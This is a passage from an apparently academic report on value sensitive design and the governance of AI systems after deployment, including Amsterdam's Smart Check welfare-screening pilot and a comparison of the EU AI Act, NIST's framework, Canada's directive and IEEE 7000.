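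### When the reasons run out

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) illustrates the problem with two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the other scores 3 and 9. Both total 12, but this doesn't show that the reactors are equally good, because there is no exchange rate between a point of security and a point of sustainability. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. A survey could show what exchange rate people would accept, but not whether they ought to accept it.

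Some of these choices are still easy. If a security score of 3 is unacceptably low, the planners have to choose the first reactor. If both reactors are acceptable, Kozlovski argues that they may be "on a par", a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, meaning that neither is better overall but they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a tiny improvement to one would settle the choice, but raising the second reactor's security to 3.1 would not. People can toss a coin between equal options, but when options are on a par they have to commit themselves to one, for example by deciding that theirs will be a green town and choosing the more sustainable reactor.

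Kozlovski's rule of thumb is that the people affected by a choice should make the commitment. He considers a news feed that could show users either a range of opinions or mostly opinions they already share. The choice might fall to the company, to each user, or to the government if the feed affects society at large. The rule is sensible, but he admits that philosophers have not yet properly explained whose commitments count in a group. Somebody also has to judge beforehand that both options are acceptable, which opponents of a system often deny.

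Formal methods still require someone to make a judgement when values conflict. The value dams and flows method, for example, gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the thresholds. A handbook chapter summarised by Delft Design for Values concludes that methods that do not look for an optimum produce no single best design, and so leave part of the conflict unresolved.

### Whether the method needs an ethical theory

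In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD has no method for separating moral values from whatever stakeholders happen to want. Suppose most of a housing association's tenants want repairs for recent immigrants to come last. If the design team built this preference into the system because a survey showed that tenants consider it important, the team would commit the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what people ought to value from what they do value. Building on this objection, Jacobs and Huldtgren argue in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018) that teams should openly adopt an ethical theory at the start, so that they have stated reasons for rejecting some wishes and ranking the rest.

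Jacobs and Huldtgren think very general principles, such as the utilitarian principle of maximising welfare, are often too abstract to pick out one design. Reasoning from settled cases to similar new ones is more concrete, but it tends to leave unstated the principle people need to tell which cases are similar. They therefore prefer a "mid-level" theory, a small set of principles for one field, as in biomedical ethics. Each principle binds people unless an equal or stronger obligation conflicts with it. A team makes a principle concrete by specifying who must do what, to whom, when and how. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles. For instance, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept respect for autonomy in medical research.

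Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people may rank and balance the same principles very differently. They also let practitioners choose the ethical theory, and *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review, notes that this leaves designers much discretion. A team could choose a theory that favours its plans. Kozlovski adds that the original conflict returns if the theory has several basic values. For example, one version of VSD for healthcare robots is based on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A robot may lift patients more competently than a tired nurse but less attentively, and the theory does not determine which matters more.

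Defenders of VSD have a good reply to the demand for a single moral theory. They say VSD is a formative framework, meant to shape designers' attention and inform their judgement without prescribing an answer. People disagree about moral theories, so a method committed to one would have little authority among those who reject it. Teams also need to be free to respond to settings that no theory anticipated.

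However, the reply relies heavily on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 list of grand challenges, where they write that many VSD projects have assumed that the research team's practices, organisational policies or the law would support "doing the right thing", without examining power. They also leave open who would decide whether a project should adopt an ethical framework. An ethical theory can still help rule out options and expose the reasons for a choice, but it does not give anyone the authority to choose.

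### Rules for putting a system into use

In *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020), Cenci and Cawthorne argue that a decision is legitimate only if people have a procedure for combining values, justifying priorities and turning them into binding outcomes. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues write in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* (2026) that such a procedure matters most when a public body is about to put a system into use.

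Government bodies can combine data through shared infrastructure. A city planning a low-emission zone, for instance, might combine transport and environmental records. This could help reduce pollution, but the city might also watch some groups more closely than others. Once several agencies depend on such a system, they will find it hard to change the priorities built into it.

Van de Wal and colleagues find three gaps in how VSD justifies decisions. It has no principle for when a value becomes binding on an institution. It relies on agreement among stakeholders, which does not explain why one value should prevail over another. It also lacks a systematic way to resolve conflicts.

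These findings come from a literature review that synthesised 14 papers. The researchers searched Web of Science for "Value Sensitive Design" and found 94 publications, which they narrowed to 38 by title and abstract, to 16 by reading the full texts, and then to the eight most relevant. They added more papers by following citations and searching for work on public governance. They excluded papers on practical applications that lacked conceptual discussion, but those papers may describe how teams settled conflicts. The review is therefore good evidence that critics agree about the gaps, but it doesn't reliably show how often those gaps lead to bad decisions.

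As a remedy, Van de Wal and colleagues propose deployment norms, which an institution adopts before it starts using a system. The norms would determine whether it may use the system, in which configurations and with what safeguards, and which decisions need case-by-case assessment. They leave writing these norms to later research. For a model that screens benefit claims, a norm might allow it to replace caseworkers' screening only if it finds more errors per check and does not wrongly select any group more often than caseworkers do. If a council agrees on this in advance, people who have spent years on the model will find it harder to lower the standard later. But the norm would not resolve the objection of claimants who think no model should do this job.

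### Who has the power to change or stop a system

Deployment norms also have no effect on people who can ignore them. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, define power as the ability to bring about an outcome, in this case a design decision, even against resistance. They compare Apple's iPhone platform with blockchains such as Ethereum, which no single organisation controls, and identify four factors that determine how power affects VSD:

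- the degree of decentralisation: Apple can impose its idea of privacy on every app, whereas changes to a blockchain need the cooperation of several groups, who may reach deadlock;
- whether the team works at the core or the periphery: the makers of an app have to design within limits that the platform's owner sets;
- when people can use their power: Apple can prevent a design by withholding data from apps, or reject a finished app at its store;
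- the phase of VSD in which they use it: powerful parties can influence how a team defines a value, weighs it, builds it in and judges the result.

In 2017, Apple stopped apps from reading the network addresses of devices connected to an iPhone, because some apps were using them to work out people's locations without permission. This protected privacy but also disabled legitimate network tools, whose makers could object but not reverse the decision. The developers of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, had less control than Apple. After a hacker took assets worth about $55 million, they released an update that reversed the theft. Most of the people running the network adopted it, but a minority objected to rewriting the record and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

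A housing association that rents a language model is in much the same position as an app maker. Jacobs and colleagues want teams to keep monitoring who holds power after launch. They think that this is too much for a small team, and that regulators have to do part of the work. For an AI system, at least four parties could hold the power to change or stop it:

| Holder | What it can do | What it knows | Why it should not decide alone |
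|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Change or withdraw the model for every customer | The model, but little about each setting | It may lose income by stopping, and one customer's problem may seem minor |
| Deploying organisation | Stop using the system for its own cases | The setting and its own results | It has invested money and reputation, and may depend on the provider for evidence |
| Regulator | Order changes at many organisations | Whatever it can inspect or demand | It is distant from daily use and can enforce only the rules it has |
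| Independent panel | Whatever its founding rules allow, often only give advice | How the system affects people, if they are members | Nobody elected it, and its host may ignore or dissolve it |

These parties can make up for one another's weaknesses. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard used a company's algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The research institute TNO found that the algorithm gave different results for the same input, and that outsiders could hardly check whether the company was meeting its obligations. These findings led Nissewaard to stop using the algorithm, according to a government answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The municipality might not have found the faults without help from TNO, which could not have stopped the algorithm's use itself.

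### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city built the system itself and could stop it at any time. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025, and the Pulitzer Center reprinted MIT Technology Review's article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

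Investigators of social assistance applications in Amsterdam can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, so catching errors early could spare them debt.

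The city took many precautions. It used a model whose reasoning people can inspect, with 15 variables such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes three human checks. One employee would review the model's label, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

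City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, and met with it twice more. In response to the council's feedback, they reduced the number of variables and removed age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was disproportionate. The council stopped taking part, and the city went ahead with the experiment.

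The city then tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the cases the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for that model:

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
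| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures and to Dutch people by the last. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but it was a choice between values. Lighthouse Reports points out that no model can be fair by all these measures if the groups' true rates of error differ.

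On the chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

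To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had grown.

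The model then processed nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot lasting a few months in 2023. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

Some of this could probably have been fixed by raising the model's threshold. It was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The change in bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise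 about 15% of the time. The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. MIT Technology Review reports that people reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening.

The project's staff wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

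### Involvement before and after the trial

Before the trial, the Participation Council influenced how the model worked but not whether the city would try it. Staff could delete a variable the council objected to, but no change to the model could meet the council's main objection, which was to the project itself. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea because its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Even if he was right about their feelings, that does not answer their argument about proportionality.

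That argument was also inconclusive. The model looked for errors as well as fraud, and caseworkers were already sending blameless people to investigators. The elected city council could have weighed these points, but its members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city had skipped political questions such as when profiling is justified.

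The trial results achieved what the Participation Council's letter had not. Early involvement and the trial also produced different kinds of knowledge. The council gave reasons for doubting the project's purpose, which no bias test could have supplied. It also feared discrimination. Earlier tests had suggested that migrants and men would be the ones harmed, but the bias reversed in live use, which the city would have missed if it had relied on early consultation alone.

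Groot Wassink acted on the bias results, long after the Participation Council had withdrawn, so the case does not show that participation stopped Smart Check. One failed pilot also does not prove that AI cannot screen fairly, or that a council with a veto would have made better decisions overall.

Stopping the model did not make the system fair either. Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, though the city had found their screening to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city was right to require good evidence for a new model, but it should have held the old procedure to that standard too.

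### What a standing review needs

Groot Wassink could stop a pilot with one announcement because nothing else depended on the pilot yet. Once a system is in permanent use, reviewers need powers that do not depend on one official being willing to act.

Panels that weigh conflicting values first need a written mandate. It should let them question how the system works and whether the organisation should have it at all, and examine any procedure that would replace it. Members should include people affected by the system. The department that runs the system should not choose the members or set the agenda, since it could then avoid the objections it least wants to hear.

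Reviewers also need access to evidence, and the journalists' arrangement with Amsterdam is a useful example. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them aggregate results. These were broken down by gender, age, nationality and parenthood for several stages of the project, which allowed the journalists to discover the problem with parents. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A standing panel could send a statistician to run the tests on the city's computers, and require the city to keep every version of its data and model. Public descriptions are not enough, since the Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than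 staff.

The organisation should have to respond in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date and publish its reasons. This would have required Amsterdam to explain why scoring every applicant was proportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. The city could still have gone ahead, but elected members would have seen the disagreement before the pilot began.

Finally, there must be a way to suspend the system. Individual appeals are not enough, because each one concerns a single decision. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* also reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

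One workable arrangement would separate the power to pause a system from the power to end it. The panel could order a 30-day pause if the results crossed an agreed limit or the organisation missed a deadline for responding. An elected official would then decide whether to restart, change or abolish the system, and publish the reasons. This would limit the damage an overcautious panel could do and prevent a reluctant department from keeping a harmful system running by delaying. If an outside company provides the model, the contract has to allow a pause without penalty. The organisation also has to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand during a pause, and the panel should test the staff's decisions for bias too.

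## What laws and standards require after deployment

An organisation can decline to set up a review panel or give it no powers, but laws and standards can make some kinds of review compulsory, or at least expected. Four instruments deal with this kind of review: the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and the engineering standard IEEE 7000. They differ in what someone has to monitor and how often, whether affected people get a hearing, and whether anyone has to change the system when reviewers find a fault.

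### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, combines both versions. Most duties after launch concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or assigning pupils to schools, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device.

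If the council that screened housing benefit claims were in the EU, its model would very probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to public benefits. The San Francisco school algorithm is a less certain case. Its purpose is on the list, but the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a matching procedure written out in full by people arguably doesn't do that.

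The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delays the requirements for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

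The starting date for the duty to monitor AI systems after launch is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products. That date fits the Omnibus, which postponed only the classification rules and the main requirements, which are in a different chapter from monitoring. But providers have to monitor whether a high-risk system still meets those requirements, so the duty can have little practical effect until the requirements apply.

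The rules will cover a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some systems already in use may never have to comply. The European Parliament and Council make clear that having one unit on the market before those dates is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

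A private company therefore has a reason to leave an old design unchanged. If it reviewed its values, found that one was missing and redesigned the system, it would have to meet all the requirements, while a competitor that ignored the same problem would not. Under the Act, a system that keeps learning after launch does not need a new official assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one. But a provider cannot specify in advance a change that responds to a value it has not yet discovered.

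### What providers have to monitor

Article 72 requires the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider must use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, and the Act sets no interval for this monitoring.

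The results feed into a risk management process under Article 9, which the provider must review regularly. This process is much like VSD's repeated cycle but narrower, because it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reduce through design or technical information. It does not cover harm that comes from how a council organises its work. The provider must also evaluate new risks that monitoring reveals, but the duty to take measures, as worded, applies only to risks that are already known or reasonably foreseeable. That gap may be small in practice, since a risk becomes known once somebody has found it.

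Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and then to investigate the incident and correct the system. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt.

The Omnibus made the template for monitoring plans under Article 72 voluntary. The European Commission was supposed to prescribe one, but will now include it in guidance due by 2 September 2027. Providers can adapt their plans to their own organisation, but outsiders will find it harder to compare them. Article 72 still does not require providers to consult affected people.

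### What deployers have to do

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the council. Under Article 26, it must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A council could not, for example, keep a discriminatory model running while it waited for the supplier's next version. None of the other three instruments contains a requirement as strong.

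Article 26's weak point is that it ties monitoring to the supplier's instructions. If those instructions tell the council to watch error rates, the council can comply without watching anything else.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a listed system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority. Afterwards, they must update the assessment only if they consider that something in it has changed, so a deployer that never checks may never update it. They do not have to consult the people they list, although a recital of the Act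 suggests that they could involve those people's representatives.

The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment here, which saves work but may encourage them to treat fairness as a matter of data security. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The change should help with monitoring, because a council without such data can check its model for ethnic bias only by guessing people's ethnicity from their names or postcodes.

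### Complaints and orders

The Act gives affected people two rights, according to the text that Osborne Clarke compiled. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The regulator must take complaints into account in its supervision, but a complainant is not guaranteed a ruling. A person who considers that a decision based on a listed system has harmed their health, safety or rights can also demand an explanation from the deployer. These rights let people question what a system has done but do not give them a say in its purpose.

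A regulator that finds a breach must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system in no more than 15 working days. Under Article 82, it must also act against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection".

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a guide to managing the risks of AI, organised under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the guide is voluntary, and more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months.

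Its provisions for the period after launch are the most open to new concerns. Organisations should have monitoring plans that collect input from users and others and cover appeals, overrides, incident response and taking the system out of service. They decide for themselves how often to review their risk management. They should set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems, and use the reports to evaluate the system. They should also look for unanticipated risks, including those they have no good way to measure, and have a procedure for responding when one appears.

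A team that did all this would come close to practising value-sensitive design after launch. But an organisation can adopt the monitoring plan without involving the affected communities, and nobody has legal grounds to object unless a contract or law refers to the framework.

NIST is revising the document. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The new version may also have a different name. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

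The revision is an example of value change by government order. An elected government has a better claim to order such a change than a company that finds its old promises inconvenient. But biased systems will continue to harm the people they harmed before the order. An organisation that takes its list of concerns entirely from the framework would stop looking for some harms without having learned anything new about them.

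### Canada's directive

Canada's Treasury Board issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. It binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision.

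After launch, the department must monitor the system's outcomes for unintended results and breaches of the law, on a schedule it sets itself. It must also review and update the published assessment, both on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

"Unintentional" is a usefully broad word because it does not limit the department to risks already listed. If an update moves a system from the second level to the third, the department can no longer let it decide alone. The weakness is that the department judges its own system. The department must give affected people an explanation and tell them how to challenge a decision, but they take part mainly through individual cases.

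### IEEE 7000

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. It is also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It is the closest of the four to VSD, and value-based engineering, the approach that Spiekermann and Winkler describe, follows much the same process:

1. The team describes how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it may affect.
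2. It elicits values from stakeholders, ranks them and records them in a register.
3. It translates the values into "ethical value requirements".
4. It looks for ways in which the system could fail to meet these requirements, and designs controls against them.
5. Throughout, it keeps stakeholders informed about how it is dealing with their values.

The second step of value-based engineering relies on open questions drawn from moral philosophy. The team asks what good and bad consequences the system could have if many people used it, how it might affect people's character, and which of their personal principles it might offend. These questions go further than a checklist. For example, a benefit claimant asked about principles might well have said that someone who has proved their honesty should be left in peace.

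The standard is designed for concept exploration and development, and largely leaves what happens after launch to the organisation's existing life-cycle model. A later team could consult the register, but would need a reason from outside the standard to do so. The city of Vienna is among the reported users, which suggests that the early steps are workable but does not show that anyone returned to the values once a system was running.

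IEEE 7000 is voluntary. Following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that the AI Act grants to systems built to officially listed European standards.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What to monitor | Who does it, and how often | Hearing for affected people | Duty to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements; serious incidents | Provider, throughout the system's life; no fixed interval | None required in monitoring | Yes, after a breach or serious incident |
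| EU AI Act, deployer | Operation, on the basis of the provider's instructions; risks to health, safety and rights | Deployer, while using the system; no fixed interval | Complaints and explanations; no duty to consult | Must suspend use if it suspects such a risk |
| NIST framework | Performance, feedback and unanticipated risks | Any organisation that adopts it, as often as it decides | Recommended | None; voluntary |
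| Canadian directive | Outcomes, including unintentional ones | Federal department, on its own schedule | Mainly through challenges to decisions | Stricter rules if the impact level rises |
| IEEE 7000 | Values and ethical risks during design | Project team; no schedule after launch | Yes, during design | None after launch; voluntary |

### A value that nobody has named

The council's model kept selecting benefit claimants after they had passed a check. Their case is a good test of these rules because nobody had listed the value at stake, trust after clearance.

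The monitoring required by the AI Act would probably not have revealed the repeated checks. The supplier would have looked at accuracy and bias and found both acceptable, and the council would have followed the supplier's instructions. The logs would have recorded the repeated checks, but the council could have deleted them after six months. With quarterly checks, six months of logs would show only two selections, which would look like chance. The council would have needed a way for people to complain, but would not have had to count the complaints by subject.

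The Act would be much more useful once somebody described the problem in legal terms. A lawyer could argue that endless suspicion violates claimants' fundamental rights to dignity or private life. If the council found this argument plausible, it would have to suspend the model. A regulator that found it plausible could order changes even though the model complied with everything else. Article 82's reference to the public interest seems to let the regulator act on wider grounds, but only after an evaluation prompted by a suspected risk to health, safety or rights. A grievance that involves none of these, such as resentment at a chatbot's tone, would not lead to an evaluation.

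The other instruments do better in principle. Canada's scheduled search for unintentional outcomes could have revealed the repeated checks if an official had thought to count how often each person was selected. The feedback channels in NIST's framework would have suited the problem best, but the council could have ignored them. If the team had used IEEE 7000, it might have identified the value before launch and put it on the list.

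Lawmakers can reasonably argue that a company cannot comply with a value nobody has stated, and that a regulator that punished it for failing to guess would be acting arbitrarily. The law can also be updated. The Commission has to consider every year whether to extend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, citing developments since they had adopted the Act two years earlier. This is second-order learning by a legislature, but it worked because the harm was severe and widely reported, so lawmakers are unlikely to amend the Act because a few hundred benefit claimants are tired.

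Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring deployers to look for values the law doesn't name. Deployers would have to ask affected people an open question at fixed intervals, sort the answers by subject, and publish what they decided to do about each. An inspector could easily check whether a council had done this. A council could also start without waiting for a law, by adding an open question to the letter that tells a claimant they have passed.

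## How time, money and staff limit continued involvement

A council can print an open question on its letters for almost nothing, but staff then need time every year to read the answers, follow up with the people who wrote them and persuade developers to act. Reviews of published projects suggest that few teams complete the whole value-sensitive design process even once.

### How often teams complete the method

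Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched for work published under the method's name between 1996 and 2016. They found 229 publications and could read 219. Almost half of these applied none of the method's three investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical), and 63 did no more than analyse what particular values mean. Only 17 used all three to develop a technology, and only four of those reported moving back and forth between the investigations.

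Two of those four are the cookie project and the groupware study in which Miller and colleagues used value dams and flows, so the best-known examples of VSD are unusually thorough. Seven of the 17 projects recognised that values might conflict, but only one had a reproducible method for handling such conflicts. Some teams may have iterated without reporting it, since many described their methods poorly. Winkler and Spiekermann say lack of time is one reason a team might not iterate, and advise such a team to at least study people before building anything.

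Later reviews are not much more encouraging. Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) systematically reviewed almost three decades of VSD to find out what had happened to its technical investigations. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) started with 819 articles and kept nine for full review. Those nine dealt mostly with values such as trust and autonomy, and much less with employees' well-being or equity. Most came from the United States and Western Europe. The proportion kept does not measure how often VSD is used, however, because database searches usually return many irrelevant articles.

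None of these reviews measured what happened after launch. A team can repeat all three investigations several times and still stop when the product ships. The closest direct count is still Delgado and colleagues' finding that three of 80 projects involved community members throughout. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that teams often consult people in a single phase and leave governance after deployment to experts.

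Even official guidance gives less attention to the period after deployment. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommend involving stakeholders to share decision-making power, but only 15 connect involvement with public scrutiny and monitoring, a category that includes feedback after deployment.

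### Projects that end before their systems do

Much of the published work on participation comes from universities, where funding is temporary. One academic told Delgado and colleagues about starting a multi-year project in the hope of finding outside money along the way. If the money does not come, the engagement stops early and leaves the participants with nothing. Many university projects also have to fit into a single semester, which is too short to build a relationship with a community. Academics need grants to support their students and publications to get tenure, and they can publish a paper about a prototype long before anyone has used it for a year.

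When a research project ends, someone else has to take over its work with stakeholders, and that handover is easy to underestimate. Suppose a university team built a housing association's system for sorting repair requests and met with a tenants' panel for two years. When the grant ends, the association receives the software, but it may not receive the recordings of the meetings or the reasons behind each requirement. If the panel's members agreed only to take part in university research, the association may not be free to contact them. It also has no staff with hours in their contracts for running a panel.

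The team could plan for most of this while it still has money. It could ask participants at the start whether the association may contact them later, let the association's staff run the last few sessions, and keep the record of requirements on the association's computers from the first day. The continuing cost is the hardest part. Even the Wikimedia Foundation, a permanent organisation, could not keep all of ORES's models up to date. If nobody will commit to paying for the work, the team should tell participants so before they begin and set an end date for the system.

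### Deadlines, staff and pay

In companies, the product usually continues, but the schedule leaves little time to involve outsiders. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The most common ways of involving people from outside the company were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most of this happened late in development, once there was something to show. None described working out a system's objective with its users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said their own management or a customer's management had set it.

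Frequent releases could in principle help, because a company that changes its product every two weeks has 26 chances a year to act on what people say, while a lift manufacturer has very few. Delgado and colleagues ask how developers could fit participation into such cycles but leave the question open. Managers' targets are part of the difficulty. Delgado and colleagues quote an interviewee from a non-profit organisation who described targets being set at the top and passed down, so that anyone who wants time for stakeholders has to "fight more with management".

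Deadlines can sometimes help. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people from commercial AI labs and three outside experts. One interviewee found that a product team's goals focused conversations with the public and produced much clearer feedback. Another had brought people together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, and the company saw no useful result. But researchers without product deadlines had more freedom to design jointly with participants. A team reviewing a system already in use has a specific subject to discuss, because people can describe how the system recently affected them.

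Staffing is a separate problem from scheduling. Practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues often could not say who in their company was responsible for participation. Few had training in social science or experience with community groups, and the company did not reward those who took the work on. One said that burnout kept colleagues from finding out what other teams had already tried. A couple of people who declined to be interviewed for the study also cited burnout.

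There is less evidence about what happens when staff leave. Groves and colleagues expected the technology industry's layoffs of that period to matter, but did not study them. In several of the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, user experience specialists dealt with the participants and passed the results to the developers. One person on the technical side said they "hardly got to talk to them at all". If such a specialist resigned, the developers could lose the only colleague who knew the participants and understood what they had meant.

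Participants' own time is the cost organisations can most easily leave out. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) gave each of their 17 participants a £25 voucher for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, or £10 an hour. These were young AI researchers who could join from home. A parent who had to pay for a babysitter and two buses to attend would lose money at that rate.

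An organisation that offers participants nothing in return tends to recruit whoever is easiest to reach. A researcher on a social welfare project admitted to Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with people it could easily contact and had left out the group it most wanted to benefit. If a council does pay, a benefit claimant who earns €360 from a year of panel meetings may have to declare it as income, so the council should check the rules before offering payment.

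### What companies gain from listening

Companies have a commercial reason to listen to some people. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that engaging with people should help a company build what they want, and so make it more profitable. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, respondents' main reasons for involving stakeholders included understanding their needs (58%) and making the product more usable (48%). Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system affected.

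The argument from profit supports involving customers but not indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it. Of the respondents, 32% said that their system affected such people, and 11% had involved them. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved members of the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether a group was more likely to be involved when the system affected it. They found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Their percentages imply that three of the 37 respondents who expected their systems to affect the public had involved it, compared with two of the other 93. The first rate is almost four times the second, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the gap. The more telling result is that 34 of the 37 had not involved the public, even though they expected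 to affect it.

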